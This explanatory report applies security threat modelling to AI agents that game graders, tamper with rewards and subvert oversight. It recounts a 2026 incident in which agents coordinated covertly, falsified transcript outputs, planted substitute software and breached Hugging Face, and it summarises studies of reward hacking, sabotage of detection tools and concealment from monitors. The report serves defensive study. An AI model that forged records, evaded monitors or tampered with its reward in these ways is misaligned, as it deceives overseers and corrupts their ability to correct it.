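# Threat modelling for reward tampering and oversight subversion by AI agents

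## Threat modelling, and how AI agents are trained, graded and monitored

Threat modelling means working out how someone could attack a system before anyone does. Security engineers diagram the system, list what could go wrong in each part and decide what to do about each problem. They developed the practice for ordinary software, with much of the work done at Microsoft from about 1999, and have since applied it to hardware and cloud services.

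AI agents are a newer candidate for threat modelling. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, open files or use a website over many steps. Developers train agents by scoring their work. A high score normally means that the agent did the task, but it can also mean that the agent tampered with the scoring. An agent might alter its score or the records of what it did, or interfere with the people and programs that supervise it. Threat modelling seems a natural way for developers to list these possibilities, but it is less clear how well it suits that purpose. This discussion therefore starts with a system on which it plainly works.

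### Four questions about a blog

Definitions of threat modelling differ. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, calls it a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence. *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, describes a family of structured, repeatable processes for making rational security decisions. Practitioners agree more readily on four plain questions. Their wording came from years of revision between 2006 and 2014, according to *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) by the security consultant Adam Shostack. MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, applies them to a small blog with a comment section, a contact form and a login.

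The first question is *What are we working on?* Teams usually answer it with a sketch that has boxes for the web server, the blog software and the stored comments, and arrows for the data that moves between them. They then mark the assets on the sketch. An asset is anything whose alteration, loss or disclosure would do harm. MDN lists passwords, session cookies, readers' personal data and unpublished drafts. The published posts are also assets, even though everybody can read them, because a stranger who rewrote them would do damage. Assets that are open to view but valuable only as long as nobody changes them matter a good deal when the system is a training run.

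Next the team draws trust boundaries, which are lines where data or commands pass between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. The most obvious one on the blog runs between the reader's browser and the server. The owner controls the server, but the browser may send anything. A comment crosses the boundary whenever somebody presses "post", so the server has to check it. The places where an outsider can touch the boundary make up the attack surface, which NIST's glossary defines as the points where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. On the blog, these are the comment box, the contact form, the login page and any script that the pages load from another company.

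Then the team asks *What can go wrong?* Someone might post spam, hide a script in a comment, or take over the owner's account. Many teams work from a checklist such as STRIDE, which names six kinds of threat. Shostack words the question without jargon so that people who have never heard of STRIDE can answer it and nobody gets stuck on what counts as a "threat".

The question *What are we going to do about it?* has several possible answers. The owner of the blog can remove comments (eliminate the threat), admit only registered users (reduce it), hand comments to an outside service (transfer it), or tolerate some spam and monitor it (accept it). Teams do threat modelling early because a design is easy to change on paper. Shostack compares it to measuring twice before cutting, because teams that find a flaw late have fewer choices and end up arguing about priority.

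*Did we do a good job?* is the hardest question to answer. Shostack began with mechanical checks (is there a diagram, did we find threats, did we fix the problems) and later took the question to mean whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient. Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, chose the wording "a good enough job" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*. Neither version includes a way to measure the work. In *Threat modeling* (2020), Yskout, Heyman and colleagues studied 20 projects that the Belgian firm Toreon ran for nine customers. A typical project involved about ten people, and the experts alone spent an average of 69 hours on it. In the one project that the researchers broke down by phase, finding the threats took roughly a third of the experts' time. The field still had no validated way to tell how good the result was.

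### One training run

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by having it attempt tasks and scoring the attempts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, all of them in the business of building such tasks. In one example they give, the agent must turn raw data into a pivot table of revenue by region, working in a copy of a spreadsheet program.

The task consists of a prompt that tells the agent what to produce and a grader that scores the result. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that runs its commands and limits their effect on anything outside. Software called the harness passes the model's commands to the sandbox, returns the results, and stores a transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript as the complete record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, actions, intermediate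 results and final output. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the sandbox. For example, a transcript can end with the agent saying it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

The grader turns the work into a score. It may be a program that compares the pivot table with a reference solution, a second language model with a list of criteria, or a human expert. Programs are fast and cheap but mark down valid answers that their authors did not foresee. Language models can grade open-ended work, but their scores vary from run to run and need checking against human judgement. Experts set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. A grader may examine the outcome, the transcript or both, so an agent that can change its transcript may also be able to change its score.

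A training algorithm then compares the scores of several attempts at the same task and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in better-scoring attempts more likely. In a simple version, an attempt's influence depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every attempt scores the same, the model learns nothing from the task. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks on which 2 or 3 per cent of attempts succeed, or at least one in 64 or 128.

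Suppose that 63 attempts at a hard task fail and score 0, and the 64th tampers with the grader and scores 1. The average score is 1/64, so the tampering attempt is 63/64 above average and each of the others is 1/64 below. The update then pushes the model towards tampering, the only behaviour that scored above 0.

A monitor may work alongside the grader. It is a program, model or person that watches the agent's actions or reasoning for misconduct. A grader that checks only the finished table gives full marks no matter how the agent produced it, so the monitor checks the method. Many monitors are themselves language models. The one in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) scores how strongly a response shows signs of cheating, using whole numbers from 0 to 10. Others check the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it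 works.

Evaluations, or tests of a model's abilities or conduct, use the same parts as training, except for the update, and don't always include a monitor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs but not the evaluations from which its agents broke out in July 2026. OpenAI now requires these monitors whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation.

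### Hacking, tampering and subversion

If the grader in the pivot table example compares only the numbers in the finished sheet, an agent can earn full marks by typing the right totals into the cells without building a pivot table. This is reward hacking, because the agent earns the marks in a way the task's designers did not intend, even though the grader worked as written. If the agent instead changes the stored reference solution to match a wrong table, that is reward tampering, the kind of reward hacking that alters the scoring process, its inputs or its records. If the agent then deletes the transcript lines that show the change, it also commits oversight subversion, which is any act that makes its supervisors see less, see falsely or fail to act.

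The line between gaming a grader and tampering with it follows Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, who reserve "tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. In their running example an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and receives, at each step, the reward

R = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

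An agent can tamper with the reward function, for example by changing its minus sign to a plus. It can also tamper with the information that reaches the function, so that the program registers diamonds that are not there. Either way, the reward the agent observes differs from the reward its designers intended.

An agent can subvert oversight without tampering with its score, but oversight subversion and reward tampering overlap wherever a grader takes the transcript as an input. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a real example of this overlap, in which models tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs so that the evaluator would not notice they had cheated. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. The company found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

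Other researchers classify these behaviours differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts reward tampering among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, then sorts cases by what the model exploits, from surface features such as length and flattery up to the tests, logs and observation channels around it. NIST has two categories for cheating in evaluations: solution contamination, where a model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. Reward tampering is still worth keeping as a narrower term because the remedies differ. Designers can address the typed-in totals with a better grader, but that would not help with the altered reference solution, which they need to keep in a file the agent cannot write to.

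Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had expected. The test counted this as a failure, so the unintended method lowered the model's score. A coding agent that corrects a faulty test has altered an input to its own score, but the software's maintainer may well welcome the fix. OpenAI concedes that the boundary is difficult to draw during training, since people often want a capable agent to find hidden shortcuts.

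NIST avoids part of the problem by measuring a solution against the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. A threat modeller can at least start with the same rule, because a defender can determine which files an agent can change by examining the system, without a theory of the agent's motives.

### An attacker on the inside

In the blog example, the attacker is a stranger outside the trust boundary. Common security definitions also describe an outsider. NIST's glossary has an attacker trying to enter, and MDN illustrates its terms with a burglar and an unlocked window. Security work on AI can make the same assumption. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), lists eight types of asset in an AI system, including the model's parameters, the criteria by which people monitor it and the results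 of that monitoring. Nearly all of these would matter to someone worried about tampering by the AI itself, but the paper treats the AI as the target of an adversary who manipulates or steals it.

In a training run, the possible attacker is the agent, which is part of the system and has sandbox access and working tools because it needs them for the task. Security engineers already consider insiders, such as a clerk who falsifies accounts, but training also changes the agent, and each update tends to reinforce whatever behaviour raised its score. OpenAI reports a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The barrier between the agent and the original failed, the agent copied the original, the grader rewarded the copy, and training reinforced the behaviour. Cheating of this general kind increased over the training runs that OpenAI reviewed.

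In 2021, Everitt and colleagues could still write that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but this is no longer true. Barber and Denain note, however, that models became less prone to reward hacking over the year before they wrote. Even so, their interviewees consistently ranked robustness against it as the most important quality of a good training task.

Developers have so far defended against reward hacking largely by watching for hacks and patching them. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a task for this problem takes "many many iterations", and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. But when an agent changes the records or disables the monitor, observation fails first, and developers can't patch hacks they haven't seen.

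Threat modelling starts with a drawing of the system. The question is whether it can map the routes by which an agent might alter its reward, its records or its supervision. A route is a sequence of steps through named parts of the system that ends in tampering or subversion. The steps matter because weaknesses combine. OpenAI warns that agents can join vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into paths that a defender does not see when assessing each weakness separately. Shostack is wary of chasing threats that appear only in a view of the whole system, because the wider the view, the smaller the share of the analysis that a team can act on. His concern applies with some force to a training system that many teams build and no single team owns entirely.

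Threat modelling would succeed if it helped people identify a route by which an agent could tamper with its reward or subvert oversight before an agent took it, early enough to block or monitor that route, and without burying it in a long list of routes that wouldn't work. A diagram drawn after an incident, by someone who already knows the route, is much weaker evidence that the method works.

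## Reported cases of AI agents tampering with grading and records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents had been working together for days to fool a grader and falsify the records they thought it would read. The break-in grew out of this effort, which matters more for threat modelling than the break-in itself.

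OpenAI published its account on August 26, the same day that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI analysing the agents' messages and transcripts. OpenAI used their findings in its report, so the two accounts are not fully independent where they agree.

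### From a missing file to a break-in

On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a database file that it could not reach. OpenAI's sandboxes let agents install software from an internal package server shared by many sandboxes, and the agent left a note there asking others to upload the file. The next day other agents found such notes and began to write their own. Agents were then using the server to exchange messages, although OpenAI had given them no means of communicating. By the end of May agents had also used it to reach the internet, and by the end of June some had administrator control of the server.

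The agents' traffic crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. One internal team had seen board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the crash did not know how significant the activity was.

The evaluation at the centre of the incident was ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of target software with a particular vulnerability. The agent has to turn the vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks (22 per cent). According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to attack through the intended vulnerability. This estimate can be higher than the share of unsolved tasks because an agent can sometimes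 get the flag another way.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on the rebuilt server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack that followed ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most or all of the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

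Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Difficulty was one factor, but OpenAI also found that agents using a very large amount of reasoning were the main driver of the incident.

On July 10 an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet. The next day agents used them to get into the company's production systems. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. About 700 agents took part, running code on 41 production servers and downloading four private code repositories.

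Most of the agents in the attack were looking for information about the grader. METR had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, though METR did not check these labels closely. The attack produced little that helped with grading. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

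According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20, a week later. The company had first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 19, an internal security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity.

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents reasoned openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved these monitors after the breach to spot this kind of behaviour, so the estimate doesn't show how well they would detect a new kind.

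### A check that did not exist

According to *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher on the team, the agents discovered a universal cheat within the first four hours. The cheat gave an agent the correct flag for its task without any attack on the target. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so an agent that submitted it would have passed.

The agents thought this would not be enough. Some of them had read ExploitGym's published paper and code, which describe a second check on whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. Their instructions also warned that any other approach would fail. The agents concluded that a model would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. But OpenAI's version of the grader did not include this check.

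An agent that had already seen its flag considered itself "poisoned", because the flag now appeared in its transcript with no successful attack before it. The agents needed to stage a success that looked legitimate, and the poisoned ones also needed to remove the evidence that they had cheated earlier. OpenAI notes that these efforts did not improve their scores.

This threat would have been hard to predict from the system's design. Nothing in this evaluation graded the transcripts, so a list of the grader's real inputs would not have included them. The agents targeted them because of what they had read about a different version of the grader.

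METR also found no evidence that the agents tried to disguise their chains of thought from the grader, even though a grader that read the whole transcript would have seen them planning to deceive it. METR is unsure why, but one of its guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that graders do not read them.

### The target, the transcripts and the grader

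One agent with a large budget organised much of the work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed its assignments on. METR sorts the agent's plans by whether they would have altered the task's target software, the transcripts and logs, or the grading process.

Replacing the target would have made an impossible task possible. The agents built easier versions of many targets and stored substitutes on the package server. OpenAI confirmed that the server held substituted software under a trusted name, but found no evidence that any task ran it. The agents had not found a way to make a target reload from the server. Several volunteered to crash their own targets to see whether that would trigger a reload, although they would almost certainly fail their own task if it did not.

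Agents got further with altering their transcripts. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in doing so, and earlier counts with looser criteria found around 50 per cent. On July 9 agents managed to add false text to the recorded output of a command. By July 11 they could make a transcript show one command while the sandbox ran another. They shared the tools on the board, and at least 96 transcripts contain the results. Every case METR found was a small test, typically a harmless command shown with output it had not produced.

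These tools worked only after an agent set them up, so they could not help an agent that was already poisoned. Such agents tried to edit or delete older entries, and many changed log files inside their own sandboxes, though they usually recognised that a grader would probably not use those files. METR read transcripts from a separate logging mechanism and found no past entries there that an agent had successfully altered. Some entries did disappear when sandboxes reset. METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents' experiments had caused some of the resets, but no sign that agents could cause one deliberately.

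The agents learned least about the grader. It ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped, so no agent could observe its own grading. A few arranged for information to reach the board after they had finished, and one of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader. By July 13 the group had not found a general way to get past the checks it imagined. METR could not establish how a later, more ambitious attempt turned out. It also did not look closely at agents' final submissions, and many of the most important agents stopped before they could submit anything.

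Agents that were nearly out of budget often ran the riskiest experiments, sometimes under pressure from others. Some reasoned that they had nothing to lose because they were already poisoned, while others described their choice as altruistic. Although each agent had its own score to earn, much of the tampering research came from agents that could not have benefited from it.

In its searches, METR also found that agents often reasoned about how to get around both companies' automated security checks. Like OpenAI, it found only rare and weak signs that agents intended to deceive people. In the clearest examples, agents attached innocent-sounding descriptions to malicious changes submitted to Hugging Face. Some agents refused to join the attack, and OpenAI reports that a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. None of the agents in METR's transcripts alerted a human, though METR found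 between three and six that considered it. Some of those saw no obvious way to do it.

### How much the investigators could see

METR's evidence is unusually detailed, but the investigators got most of it late. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set contained only around 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On their third visit, in mid-August, they received about 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. They learned only then that agents had falsified some of the records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

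METR tested how complete its final set of transcripts was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked another six to a particular agent. METR concludes that its transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

The investigators could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, as many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. It made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's mislabelled change at Hugging Face was malicious. METR did not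 catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the dates to be covered, which excluded the events in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could remove confidential material from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR could not run the research model that had driven the attack. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the servers that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board in a way that mattered, but cannot rule it out.

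These limits affect METR's findings to different degrees. The finding that agents falsified tool results is very unlikely to be wrong, because the transcripts contain the false outputs. The total of 96 is a minimum, since the search missed at least one case the investigators knew about. The search found no successful edits to older entries, but this is weaker evidence that none occurred, especially for the days after July 13.

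### Seven per cent of transcripts, and no effect on the logs

Ninety-six of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 per cent, seem to contradict OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, goes further and says the statement has been proved false.

METR's figure and OpenAI's statement can both be true only if OpenAI's statement is narrower than a reader might assume. OpenAI may be referring to changes to existing log entries, and METR found no successful change of that kind either. The 96 transcripts are wrong because the agents had interfered with the tools whose output the system was recording, so the system received false output and stored it unchanged.

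OpenAI may instead mean that the agents did not mislead any grader or monitor. That is very probably true of this evaluation, but it is not very reassuring. The grader checked only the flag and the chain-of-thought monitors were not running, so a false transcript could not have misled either.

METR's evidence does not support the broader claim that the transcripts would have given a grader or monitor an accurate record. METR guesses that a model checking for the intended vulnerability would have read the same kind of transcript that METR did, including the false results. That model might still have caught the agents, because the tests were obvious, the agents' preparations were visible earlier in the transcripts, and the agents often stated in their reasoning what they were trying to do. Subtler falsification would be harder to find. METR looked for some and found none, and it argues that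 a jump from small tests to perfect concealment would probably have left intermediate cases behind.

The commentary therefore overstates its case. METR did not establish which logs OpenAI's graders and monitors normally read, and OpenAI's statement covered only attempts it had observed. But defenders should still plan around METR's finding, because protecting stored logs from editing would not have kept the false results out of those 96 transcripts. The commentary recommends having the program that runs an agent's commands sign each record and keeping that program out of the agent's reach. The program's location matters more than the signature, because an agent that controls the program can have it sign false records.

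### Cases from training and from other tests

Besides the copied software library, OpenAI found that its training had given a positive reward for another improper result. The task asked an agent to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had more privileges than it should have, used them to take administrator control, and changed the time directly.

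It is debatable whether this counts as reward tampering. The agent produced the result the task required, and the grader assessed it correctly, but the agent got that result by altering a part of the environment it had no permission to touch. Only OpenAI has seen the evidence for either case.

Two further disclosures concern agents that went beyond the limits of a test rather than altering its grading. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside organisations had seen this while testing its models' cybersecurity skills. In September, it acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They reconstructed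 the deleted pages from the site's edit history.

The wiki episode affects how far the list of known cases can be relied on, though it isn't direct evidence about graders. Outsiders could find those posts because they were on a public website. If an agent alters a grader or a transcript inside a company's own systems, the public normally learns about it only if the company notices and decides to publish.

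Fixed sets of tasks give a better idea of how often agents tamper. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks, or about 30 per cent, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The difference may be partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one of these, which rewarded fast programs, o3 took an answer that the grader had already calculated and disabled the grader's measurement of time. The 30 per cent includes milder forms of reward hacking, so it is not a rate of tampering. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

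In the Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where they knew the cheats would work. The model learned to make failing tests appear to pass. The researchers then asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

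This is one of the few reported cases in which a model damaged a means of supervision when it had no score to gain. The researchers deliberately created the conditions for it by describing the cheats and choosing tasks that allowed them. The result shows that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to sabotage oversight, but developers can't use the 12 per cent figure to estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary training run.

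In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery and ending with altering a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 per cent, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have exposed it. A version of the model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 attempts. At the time, it was not known whether a language model would tamper with its reward at all. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since the agents of July 2026 needed no such training and developed their methods together.

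### Cases by asset

The table groups the cases by what the agents reached or tried to reach. "ExploitGym" stands for OpenAI's evaluation runs of July 2026.

| Asset | Case | Did it work? | How it came to light | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target software of a task | ExploitGym | Agents stored substitutes, but no task is known to have run one | Investigation after the break-in | Good: OpenAI and METR both describe it |
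| New transcript entries | ExploitGym | Yes, in small tests in at least 96 transcripts | AI-assisted search on METR's third visit | Strong that it happened; the total is a minimum |
| Existing transcript entries | ExploitGym | No known success | The same investigation | Moderate up to July 13, weak afterwards |
| Grading process | ExploitGym | Agents learned part of a command but found no general way past the checks they imagined | Messages and transcripts | Moderate: many runs ended early and some transcripts are incomplete |
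| Descriptions that human reviewers rely on | Mislabelled changes at Hugging Face | Agents submitted them; whether they misled anyone is unclear | Search for deception | A few clear examples, no reliable rate |
| Hidden reference program | OpenAI training task with the copied library | Yes, and training rewarded it | Later review of reasoning | The company's account only |
| State of the task environment | OpenAI training task with the altered time | Yes, and training rewarded it | Later review of reasoning | The company's account only |
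| Grader's answer and timer | o3 in METR's tests, 2025 | Yes | Review of test runs | Good for the case; the overall rate includes milder hacks |
| Test results and a detection tool | Anthropic's experiment, 2025 | Yes for the tests; attempted sabotage of the project in 12 per cent of trials | Planned measurement | Controlled, but in conditions that encouraged cheating |
| Code that calculates the reward | Denison and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, in 45 of 32,768 attempts | Planned measurement | Controlled, but artificial and now old |

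## Setting assumptions about the agent: access, knowledge and incentives

Before listing threats, an analyst has to decide what kind of agent the system must withstand. An agent without write access to the grader's files cannot alter them, and an agent cut off from all others has to find every weakness itself. Assumptions like these helpfully shorten the list of threats if they are true, but false ones make the analyst leave out real threats. For example, an analyst who had trusted OpenAI's plan to keep its agents apart would have left out the message board.

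Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) state their assumptions in *Who Grades the Agent?* before describing SplitBench, their system for grading coding agents. They assume that the agent may know everything about how its work will be graded except the hidden test data, such as the expected answers, and any randomness in the tests. They also assume that the agent's code can take over whatever environment runs it. They trust the task writers, and they rely on containers and virtual machines, which confine a program to its own part of a computer, to enforce the limits set for them.

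### What the agent can reach, know and do

An agent's access often outlasts its run, because many graders have to execute the agent's code to test it, and the agent can still act through that code. Houlamy and colleagues describe a benchmark task in which an agent can alter a tool that the tests use later, so that the tests pass whether or not the agent solved the task. An analyst who assumed that access ended at submission would miss this threat.

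Access can also change what training produces. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a small experiment with simple reinforcement learning agents. The agents solved their task in all 20 training runs, but in only 4 of 20 when they had an extra action that tampered with their reward. The result may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason to list what an agent can access before asking what it is inclined to do.

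The safest assumption is that the agent knows how the grader works, because developers often publish their benchmarks and models may train on them. This assumption rules out any defence that depends on keeping the grading method secret. The agent's false beliefs also matter. The July agents prepared for a check that OpenAI's grader did not make, so the analyst needs to list the checks an agent might expect as well as those that exist.

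Models probably differ in how much such beliefs guide them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI that uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader likes and what another authority, such as its users, likes. Researchers do this to copies of the model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and see whom each copy tries to please. When vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, the effect reported in the original study did not appear.

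Capability is harder to establish. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that an agent can conceal a capability but cannot fake one. A model that completes a step in a test can do that step, but a model that fails may be unable to do it or may have held back. A threat model should therefore treat test results as a lower limit on what the agent can do, and keep threats that look too difficult for today's model on the list with a note of what would make them feasible.

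### Whether agents can learn from one another

If runs share a file store, a package server or a record of earlier work, every agent can use a route that one of them discovers. Otherwise, each agent has to discover a route by itself.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how readily cheating spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

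In a threat model, a shared record of past attempts is therefore an asset even if it contains no scores or answers. A developer who catches a cheat but leaves the record where other agents can read it may have helped the cheat spread.

Before counting a second agent as an independent check, an analyst should look at whether that agent is rewarded or penalised for checking honestly. *PROVE* (2026) describes two agents that may approve each other's work only after reading its complete log. The log is too long to send, so the rule requires them to reject everything. The work is correct, so each time an agent rejects it, the feedback marks that verdict as wrong. This penalises the agent for following the rule, even though no one has told it to cheat.

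### Why a violation can pay

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be hostile. Training reinforces high-scoring behaviour whatever led to it, so an agent can learn to repeat a violation it first committed by accident. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that if breaking a safety rule brings more expected reward than keeping it, even after penalties, training can favour agents that treat rules as obstacles to get around. Baum doubts that alignment training is enough to correct this, because an agent that can distinguish it from task training may learn to follow the rules only during alignment training.

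Models also differ in how inclined they are to cheat. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 44 model versions. Before July 2026, the newest versions of GPT, Gemini and Kimi cheated in 95 to 100 per cent of the study's episodes. After that, several model families cheated less, and five of 16 versions produced nearly two thirds of the cheating. Developers may have changed their training, although the researchers chose July as the dividing line only after seeing the data. What training rewards is a steadier basis for a threat model than one version's honesty, which could change with the next release.

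Let G be the reward for a violation that nobody detects, p the chance of detection, F the penalty for a detected violation and R the reward for complying. The violation pays when

(1 − p)G − pF > R.

The left side is the agent's average payoff from violating, since it gains G if it escapes detection and loses F if it does not. Rearranging shows that deterring the violation requires a chance of detection p > (G − R)/(G + F). On an impossible task, an agent that complies can only stop, so R is the reward the developer gives for stopping honestly. The table shows the required p for G = 1.

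| Penalty when caught | Detection needed if stopping earns 0 | Detection needed if stopping earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| F = 0 (the agent only loses the reward) | Certain | Over 50% |
| F = 1 | Over 50% | Over 25% |
| F = 9 | Over 10% | Over 5% |

Giving the agent a reward of 0.5 for stopping honestly halves the detection rate a developer needs, whatever the penalty. This makes the reward attractive where monitors are weak.

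The condition is better at predicting what training will favour than what an agent will do in a given run. Much of the tampering research in July involved agents that could not have raised their own scores. Training also cannot reinforce a violation that never occurs in any attempt, however much reward it would earn.

The value of p is easy to overestimate, because agents may learn to hide what they do. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task is unsolvable. Suppose that a monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating and 10 per cent of concealed cheating, that being caught forfeits a reward of 1, and that cheating and concealment each cost the agent 0.05. The average results are then

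open cheating: 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05

concealed cheating: 1 − 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.80.

Training that penalises an agent when a monitor catches it cheating pushes the agent to hide its cheating. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, and the developer may conclude that the penalty worked. Hochberg cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which this seems to have happened. A model that lost reward whenever a second model caught it cheating kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent.

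A heavier fine only partly solves the problem, because monitors also flag honest work. In the example, a fine of more than 8 times the reward would deter concealed cheating on an unsolvable task if the monitor never flagged honest attempts. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, the fine would have to exceed 16 times the reward. At 10 per cent, no fine would be enough, because honest and dishonest agents would be equally likely to be fined.

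The problem can also arise with solvable tasks. In one of Hochberg's examples, concealed cheating becomes the agent's better option once it believes the chance that a task is unsolvable is above 8 per cent.

According to Hochberg, OpenAI is now extending its graders to reward agents for correctly identifying broken tasks. This can displace concealed cheating only if the reward is higher than the reward from concealed cheating, which is 0.80 in the example above. A reward that high might lead an agent to report difficult but solvable tasks as broken, so the developer has to check some of the reports.

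OpenAI also leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an attempt, because a penalty might select for concealment. That concern is reasonable, but the agent then keeps any reward it gained from the violation. Repairing the flaw that the agent exploited avoids this trade-off, because cheating then earns nothing whether or not anyone notices it. However, developers can repair only the flaws they know about, so it matters whether threat modelling can reveal flaws in advance.

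### Audits when the agent can erase evidence

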